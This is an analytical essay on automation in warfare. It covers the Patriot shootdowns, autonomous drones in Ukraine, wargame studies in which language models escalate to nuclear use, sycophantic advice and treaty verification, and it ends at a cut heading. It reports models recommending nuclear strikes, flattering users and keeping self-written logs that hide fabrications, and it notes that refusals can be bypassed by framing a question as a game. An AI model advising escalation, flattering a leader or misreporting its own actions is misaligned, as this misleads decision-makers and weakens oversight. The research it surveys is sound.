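Missile defence is the best case for the argument that combat moves too fast for human judgement. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden below the horizon for most of its flight. A radar 16 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 4 metres when it is about 25 km away. The missile then arrives in 83 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

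The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and its computer need 10 seconds to establish a track, the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, and its interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. The slower missile reaches the 5 km mark after 67 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for tracking and 5 seconds for the interceptor's flight leaves a person about 52 seconds to decide. The table repeats the calculation for a faster missile and for earlier detection.

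| Distance at detection | Missile speed | Time to impact | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 83 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 25 km | 1,000 m/s | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 100 km | 300 m/s | 333 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 100 km | 1,000 m/s | 100 seconds | 80 seconds |

A trained officer can check a single track in 52 seconds. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has 13 seconds for each, or little more than one second each if they are fast. After 35 years of work on an automated weapon, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) is pessimistic about such weapons in *Patriot Wars*, but accepts that defence against a large missile attack needs a high level of automation. The last two rows of the table show that a navy can gain some time, for example by putting a radar on an aircraft to detect missiles beyond the horizon.

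A planned strike on a fixed building leaves much more time for judgement. A fuel depot that has stood for ten years will still be there tomorrow, so staff can spend hours or days checking it. A commander may want to surprise the enemy by hitting hundreds of buildings in one night, but staff can finish their checks before then. The deadline comes partly from the plan, as it does for a president who wants to launch before enemy warheads land. Some targets do impose real deadlines, such as a missile launcher about to drive away. But the ship's five seconds do not justify giving an officer 20 seconds to approve a name on a list.

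### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Automatic defence can also kill the wrong people, as American Patriot air-defence batteries did twice during the invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The sky over Iraq was much more crowded. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

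On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a power fault unknown to its crew. The battery fired and killed both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew had also trained to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that a working identification signal would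 have prevented the shooting, so Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* goes too far in arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause it.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ship's officer has against a single slow missile. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

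After the Tornado incident, commanders added a human check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but one battery fired at once because it was still in automatic mode. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The new check failed because the officer either did not know that the order would let the batteries fire or forgot under pressure.

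The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, better data sharing between air-defence systems, repairs to the identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry said every aircraft should test its identification signal with a controller after take-off. The Army changed its training and added oversight of firing decisions, but Hawley writes that similar incidents still occurred in later tests.

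The Patriot did well in its main task, as the board judged that eight of the nine missile interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. But after a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. This is a problem for the first premise of the speed argument, since firing too quickly at the wrong aircraft led to a restriction that deprived the force of its fast weapon.

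### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, much of the pressure to automate comes from jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jammers near the target drown out the signal, and buildings or hills may block it as the drone descends. The pilot therefore selects a vehicle while the picture is still clear, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last stretch.

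At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. A shell fired from 20 km away takes longer than that to land, so the pilot's information is fairly recent by the standards of war. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack if a bus pulls up.

In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a Norwegian report on how jamming is driving the use of AI drones, found that pilots still flew drones to their targets by hand. An army can sometimes keep the pilot's link despite jamming by using fibre-optic drones, though the cable limits their range. These drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia has linked the long-range drones it uses to attack Kyiv into a radio network, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026).

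On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. Its operators had sent it to the station and left its software to pick the final target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. The software could reportedly recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them.

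Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had no antennas for contact with an operator, the group of about six sent no radio signals, and experts found code for recognising targets. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. That paper had said only weeks earlier that nobody had fielded full autonomy on a drone. Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

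A person still made the most important decision in Zaporizhzhia, which was to attack a petrol station in a city, so the case is weak evidence about how machines select targets. It is better evidence of what an army loses when it gives up the radio link, since a pilot watching live video might have steered round the building or called off the attack.

Russian drones killed 10 people and injured 59 in the centre of Kyiv on 2 December, according to *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old* (Heins, 2026). In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, says that the city's jammers block satellite navigation and radio control, so drones that guide themselves now hit the city "practically 'at random'".

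Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator. They run on small computers that cost about $100. "Autonomous guidance" can mean either ability here, and it is unclear how many of the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets.

Fedorov said in September that drones carried out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that people steer until impact. There is no reliable public figure for the share of strikes in which software picked the target.

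### Limits set before launch

The main reply to the speed argument is that people can exercise their judgement earlier. A commander who will lose contact with a drone can still decide beforehand what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A short deadline or a broken radio link does not affect a decision already made. The narrower missile criteria that the British inquiry wanted for the Patriot are a limit of this kind.

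This works when the facts the commander relied on are still true at the moment of attack. Suppose a civilian vehicle passes close to an enemy radar once every two hours on average, at random. The chance that at least one passes is about 8% in ten minutes, 39% in an hour and 95% in six hours. A commander who has just watched the site can reasonably release a drone for ten minutes, but after six hours the observation is nearly worthless.

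If civilians enter the area after launch and the drone has no working link, their safety depends entirely on its software recognising them and breaking off the attack. Few commanders could be sure of that in a city. A stricter time limit makes such cases rarer, but more drones then come down without finding anything to attack.

Jamming can also defeat the limits, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its permitted area, though its clock will still work. Its makers must also decide what it does then. According to a Financial Times report that the news site Vlasti summarises in Ukrainian, Beskrestnov said that the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target while it has fuel, and that another program makes it strike anywhere. Under Directive 3000.09, a jammed drone that could not finish its attack as intended would have to stop,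 because it could not get further input from its operator.

To restrain a swarm, a cap on attacks has to cover the whole mission, because a separate cap on each weapon does little. Most small attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, so each is already limited to one attack, and an army that launches 500 of them has authorised up to 500 attacks.

### Clashes that neither side ordered

The limits on one side's weapons are also little help in predicting what happens when they meet another side's. In a hypothetical case, armed drone boats from two rival navies patrol the same strait. One boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other side's software classifies this as the start of an attack and points a targeting radar at the boat. The first boat's software treats the radar as hostile and fires. Nearby boats on both sides fire back. Every boat has operated as programmed, and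 the exchange may be over before either government hears of it.

Testing is unlikely to rule out an accidental battle between rival navies' boats, because each navy can test its own software but not its rival's. Even if only one meeting in 10,000 produces a false alarm, boats that meet 50 times a day will have nearly two false alarms a year. Each could become a battle if both sides return fire automatically.

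There is no public record of two automated forces fighting by accident, but a third Patriot incident in 2003 came close. A crew had left their battery on automatic while they took cover, and it targeted an American F-16 that its radar had mistaken for an enemy, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to the Defense Science Board, the F-16's pilot fired on the battery, believing it was the enemy's. But both the battery and the aircraft were American, and the F-16 was under a pilot's control.

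Stock markets offer a partial comparison. In May 2010 automated selling helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes, and they began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one key contract for five seconds. No comparable institution can halt both sides when rival navies confront each other.

Each navy could still separate defence from retaliation. A ship may have five seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, but it rarely has to return fire that quickly. Automating interception but requiring an officer to order any return fire would protect the crew and give someone a chance to find out what happened. However, the attacker may launch again in the meantime, and a ship with few interceptors may not be able to wait long.

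## Whether AI advice makes leaders more likely to escalate

A president deciding whether to start or widen a war usually has more time than an officer under missile attack, and first hears from many people, some of whom now use AI. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who studies how AI models behave in simulated crises, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that models already advise strategists and shape their discussions, though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

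AI advice could push a leader towards force in three ways. A language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) may recommend escalation more often than a human expert would. It may support whatever the leader already favours, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may produce plans so quickly that the leader acts before anyone has questioned them. A more cautious model would correct a bias towards force, but it would not stop a leader from acting too quickly.

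Most of the research concerns AI models' bias towards force. In nearly all of it, a model plays the leader or recommends an action to no specific person, so the research cannot show what a real leader would do with the advice.

### The first simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model play eight fictional countries in a 14-day simulation. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with ten runs for each starting situation. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points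 out.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the game with a small model, Mistral-7B. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think through de-escalation strategies before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if such a short instruction can lower the score that much, a careless or belligerent one might raise it.

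In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then played the same game, 80 times in each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

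The models were more cautious than the experts in some respects. In the opening move, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. A planning staff should worry more that the models played "pacifists" and "aggressive sociopaths" in much the same way. An analyst who asked one of them how a cautious rival and a reckless rival would respond might have got the same answer for both.

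### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the game's random accidents escalated. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing.

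GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from the rest of the scenario. In one deadline game, for example, the prompt told both sides that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

In a much larger test, models recommended nuclear use far less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another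 Chinese model.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model's answer was a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision, 30 times in each condition. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate, and the instructions said its leaders expected it to "WIN". GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was already certain to win.

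### Why the results differ so much

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched every time in Touchent's English games, almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen's team, and went from restraint to nuclear strikes within Payne's tournament. Its behaviour varied too much for a single escalation rate to describe it. The results differ partly because the tests differed in the options they gave the models and in what the models lost by showing restraint.

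| Test | Choices | Cost of restraint | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 27 actions a day | None fixed; nobody wins or loses | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 21 actions over two moves | None fixed; no best choice by design | 48 expert teams |
| Payne | 30 actions a turn | Territory, if the rival is more forceful | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Five options, one question | None; no correct answer | None |
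| Touchent | Scale from 0 to 10, one decision | Gives up a guaranteed win, or gains nothing | None |

In Payne's game, the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A leader who made concessions would usually fall further behind. In real life, concessions can end a crisis, as they did over Cuba in 1962, when the United States secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey. But the rules cannot fully explain the escalation in the game, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played one of the same scenarios for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

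In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that AI players in a border dispute avoided war when they set their own aims. The players began using nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its terms. This result is suggestive, but the researchers ran each version only a few times. The players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which could have affected the result too. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effects of goals and menus. A defence ministry that plans to buy such a tool could probably run this experiment at little cost.

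Training data may also make AI advice more escalatory. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn much more from the threats than from the doubts.

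Small changes in wording can matter as much as goals. In Touchent's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning. The rate was 93% with an added instruction to write its analysis in English, and 37% when the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese. A stable view about nuclear war probably does not explain all three figures.

The advice can also depend on which country the model is advising. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. An earlier test, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, found that models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the earlier test was not limited to nuclear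 options. Some differences may also reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested newer models and found a pattern that doctrine is less likely to explain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its own side's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States. The related model Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so a government could change the advice it gets just by switching models.

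Models may also behave differently if they treat the crisis as a game. Rivera's team told the models that their actions would have real consequences. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A launch in that game is therefore weak evidence of what the model would recommend in a real crisis. Refusals are also an unreliable safeguard if an aide can get round them by calling the question an exercise.

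### What people do with the advice

Rivera and colleagues warned that leaders might come to rely on AI advice and follow it with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge. Experiments on automation bias make this plausible but do not test it. The cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues had to identify aircraft, which is very different from deciding whether to start a war.

The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed economic and similar choices with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning, but the paper concludes that a flattering conversation does not necessarily distort the decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice,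 but that neither changed what they did when their choices carried real rewards. By contrast, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems.

None of these people was a national leader. A president has experienced advisers, but also a reputation to protect and staff who may already be reluctant to disagree. Sycophancy can also be hard to notice. If a leader asks a model how best to punish an attack, for example, answering the question implies that punishment is the right response, even if the answer doesn't praise the idea.

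No published experiment seems to have compared how senior officials handle the same crisis with and without advice from a current model. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies alter people's decisions. An experiment to test this would be expensive, because detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of teams choosing force would require about 290 teams in each group. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 48 teams in total.

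### Less time to think

In October 1962, when President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and most of his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike. After several days of argument, they chose a naval blockade. They did not know that Soviet forces on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. If an AI system had given them a polished strike plan in the first hour, the argument might have ended before the blockade won support. The plan might also have exposed the risks of a strike sooner.

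The best-known wargame on speed was more about weapons than advice. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the think tank RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. They ran no comparable games without those systems, so it is hard to know how much speed contributed to the escalation.

Time pressure could affect the model as well as the leader. If staff tell a model that the president must act within an hour, its advice may be more forceful, as Payne's deadline games suggest. Staff may also have less time to question it. They could ask again without the deadline and compare the answers. They should also check whether the deadline comes only from their own plan.

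### How AI could restrain a leader

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that AI could improve decisions in a crisis by challenging a leader's assumptions and pointing out neglected alternatives. This could help break up groupthink or stop advisers from fixing on the first option they hear. Fear for their careers may also keep junior officials from telling a president that a plan is reckless, and that fear would not affect a model's output.

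Panda and Reddie likewise think models could help human players in a wargame think through an adversary's possible responses. This is a better use of a model than asking it what to do. A list of possible Chinese responses to a blockade is useful if it contains one that the staff had missed, even if the model cannot identify the most likely one. Sycophancy is also less of a problem when a model is asked to find the flaws in a plan.

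The evidence for these benefits is no stronger than the evidence that AI advice makes leaders escalate. Elbaum and Panter showed that an instruction can make a model's advice less escalatory, but they did not show that such advice would restrain a president. Leaders can also ignore a critic. George Ball, a senior official, regularly argued against the Vietnam War to Lyndon Johnson, who escalated it anyway.

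### Rules for using AI in a crisis

Pentagon directives do not bind the president's own staff, so rules for them would have to come from the president or Congress. The evidence does not show whether AI advice makes leaders more or less likely to escalate, so it is hard to justify either banning it completely or using it without safeguards.

Governments could begin by limiting who uses these tools and for what. Trained analysts could use them to search intelligence, list options and criticise plans. Recommendations to use force should come from a named official who has checked the evidence and will answer for the advice. Otherwise a leader might consult a chatbot alone, with nobody present to notice a question that invites a particular answer.

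Human advice has to be independent to be useful. If three agencies consult the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. At least one group of advisers should write its assessment before seeing any AI output, and the leader should receive both the assessment and the AI output. The advisers may still defer to the AI afterwards, as people did in the drone simulation, but there would be a record of their original assessment.

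Testing should cover the exact version that officials will use, including its instructions and data sources, because a change to any of these may change the advice. Testers should repeat each question many times, swap the countries, reword the prompt, add and remove deadlines, and include options to wait or negotiate. They should compare the answers with those of human experts and repeat the tests after every update. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) goes further and argues that wargames using language models should be kept out of planning and crisis response unless they have an auditable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use.

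Companies that supply AI systems should not be the only ones testing them. Scale AI, which wrote the nuclear benchmark with CSIS, was also developing military decision systems for the US government, according to Rivera and colleagues. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not replace human judgement in national security, and the researchers published their scenarios and answers so that others can check them. A government should still have its own staff, or an outside body with no contract at stake, repeat the tests.

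Finally, the system should automatically record every prompt and answer, the version of the model, what reached the leader and who disagreed. Keeping only the final briefing would hide an easy form of manipulation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in ten, an aide who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 41% chance of getting it at least once. The aide could then show the president only that answer. This would be a clear example of "decision laundering", which Matlin lists among the dangers of AI wargames.

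Automatic records would not delay a decision, but officials who feared a later inquiry might switch to private tools that keep no records. A rule on records therefore needs to be paired with a ban on unapproved tools in crisis work. It also needs inspectors with clearance to read the logs. Even then, the president could ignore both the advice and the rule.

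## Whether rivals would keep such rules and anyone could check

Inspectors with the right clearance can read their own government's logs, but not a rival's. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that Congress created, called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, quotes and disputes that verdict in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and adds that governments have sometimes used the difficulty of checking as a pretext for rejecting agreements they disliked.

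### Why software is harder to check than missiles

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI systems offer no measurement comparable to those used to verify limits on missiles. Missiles are large enough to count, and inspectors can use physical measurements to distinguish types that look alike. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked much the same inside its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the canister.

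A drone that waits for a pilot's command can look identical to one that picks its own targets. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that converting one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch. Even an inspector allowed to read the code would learn only which version was installed at the time, and a technician could load another an hour later.

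Outside observers see only the strike, though wreckage sometimes helps them judge whether a person controlled the weapon. The reported lack of antennas on the Zaporizhzhia drones is good evidence that nobody was steering them. An antenna would be much weaker evidence that someone was, since the software might attack without waiting for a signal. Decision-support systems leave no wreckage, and the damage from a strike doesn't show whether an officer studied the target for an hour or for 20 seconds.

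### What each side gains by cheating

The table gives one side's scores in two imaginary rivalries, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. The rival's scores mirror them.

| Own choice | Prisoner's dilemma: rival keeps human control | Prisoner's dilemma: rival automates | Stag hunt: rival keeps human control | Stag hunt: rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human control | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
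| Automate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, automating gives each side a higher score whatever its rival does, so both automate and score 2 each, when they would have scored 3 each by keeping human control. In the stag hunt, each side prefers human control as long as the other keeps it, but fear that the other will automate can still lead both to do so.

In a stag hunt, a state does better by keeping human control only if its rival is likely enough to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps human control, keeping it scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and automating scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so keeping control is better when *p* is above one half. If keeping control while the rival automates could mean losing a war, and so scores −2 instead of 1, *p* has to be above 0.8. Inspections can give each state that much confidence in the other.

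In a prisoner's dilemma, a side is still tempted to cheat even when it knows its rival is complying. Checks help only if a cheat loses something when caught. Suppose the rivalry lasts ten years, with one set of scores a year, and the honest side automates as soon as it catches the other. If both comply, each earns 30 points. A cheat who escapes notice for *k* years earns 4*k* + 2(10 − *k*), which is more than 30 only if the cheating stays hidden for over five years, so an imperfect check can still deter cheating if it would expose it sooner than that.

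To find out which column describes a real weapon, analysts should ask what an army would do if it knew its rival was following the rules. Exercises could pit supervised and autonomous versions of the same drone against a supervised enemy and compare the results. Analysts also need to know how fast the honest side could catch up. A rival's cheating is a setback if the honest side can load its own software within a week, but it could be decisive if that software needs three years of testing.

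Where jamming is heavy, attack drones look like a prisoner's dilemma, because enemy jammers cut the radio link and so give each side a reason to make its drones autonomous whether or not the other does. The spread of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine is some evidence against this, since the cable lets a pilot keep control despite jamming. Automatic return fire between navies looks more like a stag hunt, because a navy gains little by automating it if its rival has not. If both automate it, one misread radar signal could start a battle.

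### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will wait for orders, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards. During an attack, the operator's console would record what was on the screen, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired, and the army would keep both records.

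Software would then compute a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, would store the code and the time. The console would also send its code to the weapon, to show that the two were in contact. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the details could no longer help an enemy, they could ask for the record of a particular strike and check that it still produced the same code. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

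The seal protects only records that exist, and an unregistered drone would produce none. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in software that acts on a user's behalf. In an experiment it cites, a hash-sealed log kept by the software itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. Weapons inspectors should therefore choose which strikes to examine from satellite images, wreckage and witness reports, not from the army's own list. If 2% of strikes broke the rules, a random sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The army would then have to produce a valid record of that strike or explain why there was none.

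Many small drones destroy themselves when they attack, so Altmann would have them send their data home just beforehand. The link is most likely to fail then, so an army could often blame jamming for missing data. The scheme also assumes a rule that a person must choose every target. If a treaty allowed radar-hunting drones within a set area and time, the army would have to seal the drone's instructions at launch instead. The recording starts only just before the operator selects a target, so it might not show how long anyone had studied the evidence.

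### Tests, visible limits, inspections and intelligence

A government could invite its rivals to watch a drone break off an attack when an ambulance appears, in a test they had all agreed on. This would show how the drone behaves with that day's software, but not that it cannot attack without orders. The rivals might also learn how to fool it. Shared tests are more useful for preventing accidents, because two navies have a common interest in knowing that neither side's boats will misclassify a swerve as an attack.

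Inspectors could check limits on visible features without examining software. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, since bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, but about 40 countries already had armed drones by 2024. A narrower agreement could cap range, size or numbers. A range limit would keep drones away from a rival's cities whether or not anybody was steering them, but it would restrict supervised drones just as much, which armies would resist. Small drones are also easy to build and hide, so caps suit large aircraft and ships better.

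Inspectors could also visit bases and watch manoeuvres. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials, which are hard to hide. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2013, because a country at war can test its software in combat.

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns large models in data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspections can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out more than 20 methods and combines them into six layers. Such methods might one day help check planning software that runs on large models, but they would miss a drone that recognises targets with a $100 onboard computer.

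Intelligence agencies can look for weapons behaving in ways that human operators could not produce. Altmann's examples are reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Neither is conclusive, because a treaty might permit fast automatic defences, and outsiders rarely know how many operators an army has. A government with better evidence may refuse to publish it for fear of exposing its source.

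### What agreements achieve with and without inspectors

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification depends on rivals having much to lose from undetected cheating and enough trust to let inspectors in.

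The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats. Checking is difficult because a vaccine plant can also make weapons, and rules on autonomous weapons face a similar problem because a drone that operates under human supervision can also operate without it.

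The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate that can establish what happened in a suspected violation, but other governments have to decide whether to act on its findings. By July 2023, the inspectorate had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons. A joint investigation by the inspectorate and the UN found the Syrian government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate within weeks of that finding.

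Some rules last without anyone checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. Armies probably have little to gain from either, so this is weak evidence that they would give up a weapon they considered decisive.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a better precedent. Ships from the two navies had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear and signal their intentions, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies met every year to discuss complaints. They needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Dangerous encounters became less common, though in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

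Rival navies could write similar rules for drone boats, such as a minimum distance, a signal before sharp turns and a ban on pointing targeting radars at each other. Observers could check compliance without knowing whether a person or software was steering. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) looks at such confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. These measures would make accidental battles less likely but would not protect people on a target list.

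### Leaving openly

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five had given the required six months' notice and cited the threat from Russia. Russia had never joined the treaty, so closer inspection of its members would not have removed that threat. In terms of the stag hunt, holding back alone had become more dangerous. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

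Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal, because the treaty keeps a member bound until its war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same countries would face the same pressure.

### The US-China incident channel

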